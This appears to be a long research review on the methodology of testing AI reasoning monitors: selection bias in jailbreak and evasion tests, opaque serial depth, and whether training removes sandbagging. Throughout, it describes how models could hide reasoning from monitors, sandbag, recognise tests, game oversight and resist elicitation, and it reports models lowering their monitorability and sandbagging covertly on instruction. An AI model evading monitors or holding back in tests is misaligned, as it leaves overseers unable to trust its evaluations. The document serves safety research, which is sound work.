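This problem occurs in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request and the second from a single response. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that the first method was better.

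Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses to each unmodified harmful request from an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. At least one response complied for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods reported an 88% success rate on that model for the best method, with about 50 attempts. The two studies didn't judge success in exactly the same way, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent power may have come from the number of attempts.

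The same control would be useful in a monitoring test. If an automated search makes 1,000 attempts, testers should also make 1,000 attempts on the same tasks with just the plain instruction to hide. Only the difference between the two results measures what the search added beyond repetition.

Grading errors accumulate too. If a grader wrongly records an undetected success in 1% of failed attempts, a task that the model never completes has a 39% chance of at least one false success over 50 attempts. In a monitoring test with a large budget, testers should individually check the runs graded as successes.

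### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Search creates a different problem when testers pick the highest-scoring prompt and report the same score they used to pick it, which tends to be too high. Suppose a red team writes 20 prompts, each with a true evasion rate of 10%, and tries each one on 50 tasks. On average a prompt will evade the monitor on five tasks, but some will do better by chance. The best of the 20 will typically evade it on about nine, or 18%. On new tasks, that prompt's rate should fall back to about 10%.

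The size of the error depends on the noise in each score. A 10% rate measured on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be about 10 + 1.87 × 4.2, or 18%. With 500 tasks per prompt, it would be about 12.5%.

This gain is not real, but an attacker who can keep trying does have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. An experiment that confuses the two could report that automated search nearly doubled the evasion rate when the search had found no improvement.

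Usually some prompts really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' true rates, *e* is that of the noise, and *κ* is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, then for independent errors the winner's score is too high by

*κ* × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

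on average. If *s* is also 4.2 points in the example with 20 prompts, the winner will score about 21% and have a true rate of nearly 16%. Half of its apparent lead over the average prompt is real, but nobody can see which half from the score.

Hu and Tang measured the effect by having language models rewrite their own instructions for ordinary tasks, such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. A rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small set of selection items, and the researchers then tested the final instruction on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

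Established optimisers had the same problem. When GEPA, a program that improves prompts by reflecting on failures, selected on 16 items, the gain on question classification appeared to be 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On classifying bank customers' queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. These tasks don't involve concealment, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a search against a monitor, but the cause would be the same.

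The cause is choosing a prompt or attack and scoring it on the same data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains this problem for researchers who compare prompts on labelled texts. In a monitoring test, the monitor looks worse than it is if the red team picks its best attack this way, and better than it is if the developer picks the best of 20 monitor prompts on the same tasks. If both sides have tuned on those tasks, the error could go in either direction.

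### Held-out tasks and a stated budget

Scoring the winning prompt on held-out tasks removes the selection error, but a small held-out set gives only a rough estimate of the gain. In Hu and Tang's experiments, using 64 held-out items removed the average bias and cut the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. They estimate that detecting gains of a few points on their tasks would take a few hundred items.

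A larger search set doesn't always give a better result for the same number of scoring calls. After 2,250 calls, GEPA had built up 91 candidate programs when it used 16 items and only 9 when it used 256, but the real gain on question classification was about the same (18.5 and 19.0 points). The smaller set made the scores less reliable but let GEPA search more widely. A red team that wants a strong attack can reasonably search on a few tasks, as long as it doesn't report the scores from that search as its result.

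What to hold out depends on the claim. Testing a prompt on fresh tasks of the same kind shows whether its success was luck, but not whether it works on a new kind of side task, and the CoT-Control result suggests that it may not. Fresh tasks are enough for a claim about an attacker who can search against the developer's exact monitor. A claim about a prompt that spreads between users also needs new kinds of side task and perhaps new monitors.

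OpenAI already plots a model's success rate in jailbreak tests against the attacker's budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed. The model succeeds at a budget of *n* only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attacks. The attackers can read the model's answers and adapt over several turns. A similar curve for a monitor would show the share of side tasks on which no attempt succeeded without being flagged, at budgets of 1, 10, 100 and so on.

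Such a curve shouldn't be extended beyond the budgets tested. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts to plant malicious instructions would get an agent to follow them. The rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. By 50 attempts, Sol's rate would reach about 65% if every scenario were equally vulnerable, but would stay at 27% if 27% of the scenarios were easy and the rest impossible.

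### Feedback on its own

None of the monitoring experiments described so far isolates the effect of telling a red team what happened to its earlier attempts. The nearest comparison comes from OpenAI's tests of whether malicious emails written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, could make dots take unauthorised actions. In the bulk version, OpenAI delivered 16,600 attack emails among ordinary ones over 100 runs. In the iterative version, GPT-Red repeatedly refined one email using the dot's responses and commands, making 2,638 valid attempts across 100 chains.

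No attack succeeded in either version, so the results can't show whether feedback helps, and a modest effect remains possible. Attempts within a chain build on each other, so it is safer to count each chain as one independent trial. Zero successes in 100 chains is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% per chain. Feedback was also not the only difference between the versions, since the bulk attacks arrived together in one long context, while each refined email arrived in a fresh one. The task was to hijack an agent, and there was no reasoning monitor to evade.

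Hu and Tang's rewriting loops also used feedback: the model saw four failures before each rewrite. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction. This suggests that more rounds of feedback don't reliably help. These results don't show how much the feedback itself contributed, because there was no comparison in which the model rewrote instructions without seeing failures.

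To isolate the effect of feedback in a monitoring test, testers would need three groups with the same number of attempts on the same tasks. The first would repeat the plain instruction to hide, the second would try new prompts without learning the results, and the third would try new prompts after seeing which earlier attempts the monitor had flagged. The effect of feedback would be the difference between the second and third groups on held-out tasks. Testers could then vary how detailed the feedback is, since an agent learns much less from a bare refusal than from a suspicion score or a written explanation from the monitor.

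## Does more help matter when the task requires written reasoning?

Advice on concealment can change how a model words its reasoning, but it can't add layers to the model. In the earlier example, a 100-layer model had to write out intermediate results at least 49 times to complete 5,000 sequential steps. That minimum is the same whether the red team simply tells the model to hide its reasoning or uses the best prompt an automated search can find. If the misconduct depends on the calculation, the text should contain some trace of it no matter how much help the model gets.

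Help with the task itself can reduce how much reasoning the model must write. If the red team supplies the result of step 4,920, only 80 steps remain, and the model can do them in one pass without writing anything. Guidance on a side task may therefore matter more than advice on hiding, because it can remove the need for written reasoning.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the limit a precise form. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a specific way to count it and gives an approximation for a standard Transformer:

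depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, *S* is the number of tokens in its context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add *n* numbers in about log₂ *n* rounds by adding them in pairs. With 100 layers, *d* = 8,192 and *S* = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600 sequential operations.

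A longer chain of thought doesn't raise this depth, because the count restarts whenever information passes through text. Prompting and RL don't change it either. But if the same model fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times before writing anything, its depth would be about 8.6 million.

### What the argument assumes

A task requires written reasoning only if the model needs the steps it writes to solve it. A model that usually writes 2,000 tokens on a problem might solve it with 200, or with none, so the length of its usual reasoning doesn't show how much it needs.

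The monitor also needs access to every place where the model can write. An agent can store an intermediate result in a file, a command or its final answer, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought will miss it. Outside testers may not receive the reasoning. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it relied on were missing.

When a task requires written reasoning, a monitor still needs the text to mean what it appears to mean, and depth can't establish that. Redwood Research counts a chain of thought as interpretable if the model first learned its words from human-readable material, even if later RL has made the text illegible. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. Preliminary evidence suggested that it might become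 less legible in the later turns of a long task.

Finally, the incriminating steps must be among those the model has to write down, and the decision to commit sabotage may be short enough for the model to make without writing it down.

### The mathematics side-task test

OpenAI tested whether models could hide reasoning that they needed to solve a problem. Each model worked on a software-engineering task while secretly solving a maths problem, and had to place the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. OpenAI kept only problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, and tracked evasion separately for the reasoning and the actions, since a monitor could also catch a model using its tools for the calculations.

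Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could solve the problems as side tasks without being detected. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor detected this every time. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed some problems that it could solve when given them alone, and GPT-6 Sol later did the same.

OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't do *steganography*, which here means hiding reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. If so, the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that doesn't require a chain of thought. Astra's covert sandbagging on multiple-choice questions is consistent with this, because choosing a wrong answer takes very little reasoning.

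Sol's failures are harder to interpret. If Sol couldn't finish the maths because it kept it out of its reasoning, the failures directly support the argument that some tasks need written reasoning. But Sol may have been unable to do two jobs at once. OpenAI could test this by setting the same side tasks without asking the model to hide them. If Sol then solved them, its earlier failures must have come from trying to hide them.

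The monitor's instruction to look for irrelevant maths also gave it an unusual advantage, because a long calculation about an unrelated puzzle stands out in a coding session. The test therefore shows that a monitor told what kind of irrelevant work to look for could still recognise Astra's maths. OpenAI makes a broader claim, that complex misaligned reasoning is unlikely to escape its misalignment monitors. A closer test of that claim would use the production monitor's instructions and a side task in the same field as the main one, such as a second programming problem. It would also include harmless coding tasks that involve a lot of maths, to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.

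Failure under one set of prompts also doesn't prove that a model is unable to hide its reasoning. The models were told to hide it, but OpenAI doesn't report giving them worked strategies, feedback or automated search in this test. Astra would still need to write out its reasoning with such help, but it might find a way of writing that it didn't find by itself.

### How much fits without writing?

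UK AISI gave models competition maths problems to solve without written reasoning and estimated each model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. The horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warns that Astra's estimate may be inflated, because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

If the increase is real, OpenAI's maths result applies to fewer tasks. OpenAI chose problems that Astra couldn't solve without a chain of thought. For a successor that could do more internally, the same rule would select harder problems, and the monitor might again catch every case. That perfect score wouldn't reflect how many more side tasks the model could now do without written reasoning. To show the change, developers have to report how many of the harmful tasks they worry about still require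 written reasoning.

OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning turned off. But Astra can still attack without writing any reasoning, as it did in some of its successful honeypot attacks.

The informal results in Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* are unlikely to come from contamination, because he wrote new questions for the test. He did so because he had suspected that Astra's high time horizon came from training on the test problems. The new questions require several facts in sequence. He ran 24 prompts, with 540 samples per model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

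One group of questions shows where Astra starts to reach the limit of its ability. The simplest asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. In the others, the model must first work out the city from increasingly indirect clues.

| Starting clue | Samples per model | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|---|
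| Belgrade | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city, which is Ulm | 20 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. He also thinks people who know the facts would need less than two minutes to answer even the questions Astra often misses. So a half-hour horizon in competition maths doesn't mean Astra can do half an hour of any kind of thinking unseen. Some maths problems take people a long time but may need few sequential steps once a model recognises the method.

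### Why didn't depth predict the rise?

Astra's architecture doesn't obviously explain such a large change. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped model, and Redwood Research thinks its depth could be two or three times that of OpenAI's previous best models.

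A model's time horizon can grow much longer while its depth increases only modestly, partly because time horizon is measured in human minutes and depth in sequential operations. Depth is also only an upper limit, and a model may use little of it for reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, simple normalisation routines account for 12,200 operations of depth but can't do any meaningful reasoning. Training can also teach a model to use the same depth better, but Redwood's measure is designed to be insensitive to ordinary post-training.

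Subramani suspects that loops help more than you would expect from the depth figure, because each loop gives the model another chance to look up a memorised fact. His experiment can't test this, since Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a small change in depth doesn't rule out a large change in what the model can do unseen, so a developer has to test for that directly.

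### Testing a model without its chain of thought

The basic test is to turn reasoning off, ask for an immediate answer and score the model on problems that people have been timed solving. Schulz explains that this test can overestimate or underestimate what the model can do without its chain of thought.

A test of what a model can do without written reasoning overestimates the model if it still reasons somewhere in its output. Even when the part reserved for thinking is blocked, the model can work through the problem in its answer. To prevent this, testers can require a single word or number, remove the model's tools and check that the developer's interface reports no reasoning tokens. Memorised problems and lucky guesses also inflate the result. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, the usual correction for guessing gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%.

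Testers can underestimate a model by giving it too little room to compute. Even meaningless filler tokens give the model more positions to work at in parallel, although they don't add depth. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, adding 500 filler tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths from 77.1% to about 89.5%, but adding ten lowered the score on a test of strategic scheming by 14 points. Testers therefore need to try several amounts and choose the best for each kind of task, using separate problems for the final score. A model might also fail on purpose, and adding filler wouldn't fix that.

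A test can also lack problems hard enough to show where the model's ability ends. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the same study. The estimate of its 50% horizon on the 31 short-answer benchmarks depended heavily on how the researchers handled this:

| Treatment of the short-answer benchmarks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use all the results as they are | 2.5 hours |
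| Add ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
| Leave out benchmarks on which scores barely vary | 9 minutes |

The researchers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which is consistent with UK AISI's estimate. But a commenter objected that the narrow range comes from the imaginary zeros, and that the data support only a horizon above 8 minutes. The objection seems right, because without those zeros the 95% interval starts at 13 minutes and has no useful upper limit.

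The 50% mark isn't a safety boundary in any case. The curve fitted with the imaginary benchmarks has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 18.7)^0.554)

where *t* is the human time in minutes. It gives Astra an 80% chance on problems of about 1.5 minutes, but still a 10% chance on problems of about 16 hours. The second figure depends too much on invented data to take literally. Still, a curve this flat means that a model can sometimes do tasks far beyond its 50% horizon, and an attacker who can retry needs only an occasional success.

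For a developer that relies on a reasoning monitor, underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the developer would expect written evidence that the model doesn't need to produce. After an overestimate, the developer could abandon a monitor that still works. It seems safest to plan around the upper end of the plausible range for the model's ability and to develop harder test problems that narrow that range.

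A horizon measured in one field may be a poor guide to the horizon in another. Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on a number puzzle to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting misconduct in an agent's actions, across the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable estimate. Schulz recommends using the same tasks that developers use to test for dangerous capabilities, but without the chain of thought. For sabotage, that means running the side tasks with reasoning turned off, both with and without step-by-step guidance. These tests are harder to control than maths questions because an agent must issue commands to act, and each command gives it another place to store an intermediate result.

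## Could a model hold back during the test, and does training it settle the matter?

A monitor may catch a model because the model can't hide its reasoning, or because the model didn't do its best to hide it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives three reasons why a model might do worse on a dangerous task than it could:

- *Harm aversion*: developers can test a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to go along with any request, but some reluctance to do harm may survive that training.
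- *Human imitation*: the model may write what a person would write in response to the instruction, instead of working out what would succeed.
- *Sandbagging*: the model may, for instance, want to look safer than it is.

An outright refusal is easy to recognise in a monitoring test because the model leaves the side task undone. Half-hearted compliance is much harder to spot, because a reluctant or sandbagging model can complete the side task, mention it in its reasoning and get caught, leaving the same record as a model that tried to hide the task and failed.

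### Prompting a model to look more or less monitorable

OpenAI tested whether models could manipulate the result of a monitorability test. It used Impossible Coding Tasks, where the monitor looks for cheating, and prompted each model to be either more or less monitorable. It took ten samples per question and measured the share of cheating samples that the monitor caught.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, recall was about the same whether OpenAI prompted the model to be more monitorable, prompted it to be less monitorable, or did neither. For GPT-6 Astra, recall was lower with the prompt to be less monitorable than with the prompt to be more monitorable. But Astra seemed unable to raise its monitorability when OpenAI asked it to.

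The prompts might also have changed which tasks Astra cheated on, and some cheats are easier to spot than others. OpenAI partly controlled for this by having a judge compare pairs of chains of thought in which the model cheated both times. The judge found Astra's cheating less visible with the "less monitorable" prompt than with the opposite prompt or none, and both differences were larger for Astra than for Sol.

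Astra's inability to raise its score rules out only one way of misleading testers. Testers overestimate a monitor whenever the model is less monitorable in deployment than in the test, and a model can create that gap either by raising its monitorability during the test or by lowering it in deployment. Suppose a monitor normally catches 80% of a model's cheating. If the model behaves normally during the test and lowers the figure to 50% in deployment, the developer overestimates the monitor by 30 percentage points. The inability to look better than normal only constrains a model whose normal reasoning is already hard to monitor.

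Astra did this on request, so the result doesn't show that it would do so by itself.

### Does the model know it is a test?

A model can deliberately behave differently in tests only if it recognises them. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments over three days, and could read its chain of thought on two of them. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports the share of samples in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test, with figures from Apollo's tests and from OpenAI's simulation built on internal coding tasks.

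| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | No figure |
| OpenAI's coding simulation | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought. The rate was 0.76% in the real coding sessions behind OpenAI's simulation, but those sessions came from a mixture of models, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. The simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI showed Sol a real record and a simulated one by Astra and asked which was real, Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

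OpenAI also checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. After it dropped every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unvoiced suspicion might. This is a bigger worry with Astra than with earlier models, because Astra often writes little and has more control over what it writes.

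A model can also notice a test without acting on it. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about its grading or monitoring and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A language model makes this judgement by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI cautions that the judgement doesn't establish cause. In the honeypot test, Astra's remarks about being graded or monitored seemed mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also speculated about the honeypot.

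A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when testers tell it to evade a monitor. The instruction makes the test fairly obvious, but this does no harm if the model then tries its best. The result is misleading only if the model also has a reason to hold back. Testers can't rule out holding back by reading the chain of thought, because that check is only as reliable as the monitor being tested. A model that can hide a side task from the monitor can probably hide a decision to fail as well.

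### The argument that training removes underperformance

Training offers a way to avoid asking about the model's motives. The developer trains the model on the dangerous task itself, either on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or with RL, and then measures it on separate test tasks. Redwood Research sets out the argument that this brings out what the model can really do. It rests on three premises:

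1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it would also hold back on the training tasks.
2. Holding back on the training tasks earns a worse score.
3. Where holding back earns a worse score, training removes it, on the test tasks too.

A developer could skip this argument by showing that sandbagging is unlikely. When Redwood Research wrote its analysis, models seemed barely able to reason their way to such a strategy, but that is hard to rely on now that Astra has sandbagged covertly when instructed to. Redwood Research also suggests looking for scores below the trend of earlier models, or for failures on tasks that should be easy. Both checks require some idea of how well the model should do, and developers have little basis for estimating that for a skill as unusual as evading a monitor.

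General helpful-only training may not be enough either. Redwood Research expects it to remove harm aversion, which would show up on many tasks, as long as the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the training. It is less likely to remove sandbagging that a model reserves for a few strategically important tests.

#### Do the training tasks expose the holding back?

Developers may have very few dangerous tasks to train on. In Redwood Research's example, a developer has ten, including evading CoT monitors and colluding with other models, and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set. Repeating the experiment with new random splits doesn't help, because whenever that task is in the test set, it is missing from the training set. The split is safer if the model holds back on several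 related tasks. With three, the chance that all of them land in the test set is 1 in 12.

Developers may also deliberately train on different tasks from those in the test, so that training doesn't simply teach the test. A model that holds back selectively can then escape the training altogether. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, reports this happening in a contest between two teams. A red team built five models, two of which underperformed on certain benchmarks unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team without the password had to work out which models were holding back, and where.

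One sandbagging model, Cedar, held back on many benchmarks. After training on a single worked science answer, it did 17% better on a hacking benchmark. The other, Oak, held back only on that hacking benchmark. Training Oak on an example from a general reasoning benchmark raised its reasoning score by 7% but did not raise its hacking score, so the blue team wrongly concluded that Oak was not sandbagging.

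Even when training and the test use the same tasks, a model may be able to tell them apart, because supervised fine-tuning shows it text that someone else wrote. It could then imitate the examples faithfully in training and still hold back when it writes for itself. Redwood Research suggests mixing human-written and model-written passages in an unpredictable order, so that the model can't tell whose words come next.

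#### Does holding back earn a worse score?

Training can't discourage underperformance that graders fail to notice. Redwood Research worries about this for models that are more capable than the people grading them, and for tasks where the model's best strategy is nothing like a human's. Training a model to copy human demonstrations of such a task could make the model worse at it.

Monitoring tests make it easier to train a model not to hold back, because no human grader has to judge how hard it tried. A program can often check whether the model completed the side task, and the monitor's verdict shows whether it was caught. A model that lets the monitor catch it therefore earns a lower reward.

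Supervised fine-tuning is harder to use, because nobody knows which chain of thought would work best for a particular model against a particular monitor. Taylor and colleagues add that training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt a reasoning model's own way of thinking. Developers would therefore probably need RL.

#### Does a worse score remove it?

Redwood Research thinks supervised training would often remove sandbagging quickly, because "don't hold back" is a simple rule and training a model to stop refusing requests takes very few examples. But rare sandbagging may survive because it barely changes the model's success rate. A model that deliberately fails 2 of 1,000 training tasks lowers that rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

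RL can also fail because it only strengthens behaviour that the model tries. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids the successful strategies during training, so there is nothing to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that models fine-tuned to hold back could resist RL meant to bring out their abilities, but supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered those abilities. Redwood Research proposes that people name a strategy, tell the model to try it and check that it does. In a monitoring test, this works only if the testers can think of a strategy that would succeed.

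Redwood Research also considers *gradient hacking*, in which a model interferes with the learning process, for instance by arranging to fail badly if training changes its goals. This is speculative and would take great self-knowledge. A more ordinary problem could arise in models that carry an internal state through very long tasks. Over a month of work, such a model might gain abilities that no practical training run could reproduce, so training wouldn't bring them out if the model withheld them.

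### How well does training work when testers know the answer?

Researchers can test how often training fails by hiding an ability in a model on purpose and checking which methods recover it. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt or starting its answer for it worked fairly well, and adjusting its internal activity didn't work.

Results from Taylor and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training on one correct answer from the relevant benchmark restored full performance in every sandbagging model they tried it on. Prompting was unreliable because some apparently irrelevant prompts improved honest models as much as sandbagging ones. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which resembles helpful-only training, cut refusals to nearly zero but revealed no hidden ability. Earlier studies had more success with this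 method, possibly because their training requests were closer to the tests.

Identifying which models were sandbagging was much harder than restoring their performance. The blue team correctly classified one of the five models after 160 person-hours without training, and two of the five after another 80 person-hours with training allowed. Classification was difficult because honest models also improved. After a single example, one honest model gained 10 percentage points on science questions, and a reference model that the blue team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a reasoning benchmark.

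Some of that improvement may be selection error, the same error that makes the best of 20 prompts look too good. For each model, the blue team kept the stage of training with the largest gain on the evaluation itself. Honest models would show some gain from this procedure even if training did not improve them.

The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many benchmarks, but harmless quirks that the red team had added to other models also triggered them. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

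Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know how well a model can evade a monitor. Detecting sandbagging would still be useful, because a model that held back would be showing evidence of deception, whatever its score.

These models may have been unusually easy to restore. The red team trained the underperformance into them directly, so they didn't need to think about when or how to fail. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might have to reason about it, which would help a CoT monitor, or it might adapt and resist the training. The study also involved only ten models and one blue team. Its benchmarks had clear right answers, and none measured how well a model could evade a monitor.

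### Does training reveal an ability or create one?

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of a model's violations before training and 30% afterward. The 95% figure was misleading if the model could already evade the monitor. But if the model learned to do so during training, 95% may be right for the model the developer deploys, and the 30% figure would make the danger look greater than it is.

Restored performance alone can't separate these cases, because even a very small amount of training can evidently teach something new. Training on a single example from the hacking benchmark raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain didn't come from the ability that the red team had locked away. On noughts and crosses, one example took most of the models close to a perfect score, but their opponent always played the same way, so they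 could win by repeating the moves in the example.

How quickly a model learns is still a useful clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much usable information a model absorbs from its training examples:

excess description length = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example *i* just before it learns from that example, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Loss is measured in bits and equals −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

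Two hypothetical models train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 93%. One model reaches that level after the first example, so it has absorbed 0.9 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100 examples and absorbs about 45 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, and training only elicited it.

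Experiments support this reading. *Bits That Count* reports that when training brings out an ability the model already has, a few bits of information from a single example are often enough to achieve much of the model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap.

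But a low figure doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can convey a lot about the rule behind a task, and that a model may improve early on just by learning the expected answer format. They also define the measure for supervised learning, so a developer who trains a model with RL against a monitor can't apply it directly. A simpler check is to give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the ability rather than revealing it.

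#### METR's fine-tuning study

METR's experiment of April 2026 raises this question for control over written reasoning. Training on 240 examples increased average compliance on CoT-Control from 2.9% to 8.8%. Nishimura-Gasparian, the experiment's main contributor, fine-tuned four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B. The examples combined ordinary tasks with instructions from the ReasonIF benchmark, such as to reason in another language or without commas. For each example, the model reasoned normally, and the researchers then edited its reasoning to follow the instruction.

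METR tested the models on 900 questions from CoT-Control. One instruction, about capital letters, was very similar in the two benchmarks, but excluding it reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. The GPT-OSS models improved more than the Qwen models. The gains were largest for instructions about upper and lower case, leaving out certain words, and repeating given sentences.

Nishimura-Gasparian takes the small amount of training as a sign that the models already had the ability. Van Deventer and colleagues' first-word experiments support this for some instructions, but not for avoiding a forbidden word, which was among the skills that improved most in METR's experiment. It is therefore less clear that training only revealed an existing ability to follow that instruction, which is the one that most resembles concealment.

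Higher compliance also doesn't necessarily mean more useful control. In one published example, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B inserted "meow" between its words as instructed, but its reasoning became incoherent. METR didn't test whether the fine-tuned models were harder to monitor, or whether the gains would carry over to agents that work over many steps. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks frontier developers are unlikely to train for this kind of control on purpose. The practical worry is that other training might have the same effect by accident.

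### Reinforcement learning can push either way

Ordinary RL reduced the model's control over its reasoning more than tenfold in OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, the small open model that OpenAI studied, but increased it in Astra. In 2025, OpenAI had concluded that RL at the scale of that year's frontier models didn't seem to make them meaningfully harder to monitor.

Reasoning length might explain part of the contrast, since RL often teaches models to think longer, while Astra tends to write less than its predecessor. This is a guess, because the two runs also differed in model size, training tasks and much else.

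Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that RL leaves a model's ability to evade monitors unchanged or shifts it in a known direction. Results from a monitoring test on an early version of a model may not hold for the released version.

Training models to evade monitors also has a mixed record. In 2025, even RL that rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for getting past its monitors failed to elicit subtle reasoning about a harmful side task. That model came long before Astra, and OpenAI's published evasion tests of Astra relied on prompts. Training would add little to the sandbagging tests, because an instruction alone already brought a specialised monitor's recall close to zero. It would reveal far more on the secret maths problems and against the full-context sabotage monitor, because monitoring worked well there and we don't know whether Astra could get better at evading it.

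## When is elicitation strong enough to support a safety claim?

A red team can always try another prompt or another round of training, so a developer that wants to rely on a monitor needs a way to decide when the red team has tried hard enough. That threshold depends on what the developer wants to claim.

Such a claim is usually made in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic would ideally like the argument to establish a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A monitor's detection rate can be one premise, but only if the red team elicited something close to the model's best attempt to evade it. There is no settled test for this, and AISI lists correct elicitation among the technical questions that recur when it sketches safety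 cases.

### Monitoring in deployment and monitoring before release

Schulz distinguishes two kinds of safety case that could rely on a reasoning monitor. In a *control* case, the monitor runs during deployment and stops the model when the model reasons about causing harm. In a *trustworthiness* case, the developer red-teams the model before release, finds no misaligned reasoning with the monitor, and argues that the model won't choose to do harm.

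The control case has two parts. The developer shows that the model can't cause the harm without its chain of thought, then shows that the monitor catches the reasoning when the model does use it. Schulz wants tests of the second part to give the model every resource a prompt can provide. He argues that if any prompt could get the model past the monitor, the developer must assume that the deployed model can get past it too, and the safety case fails.

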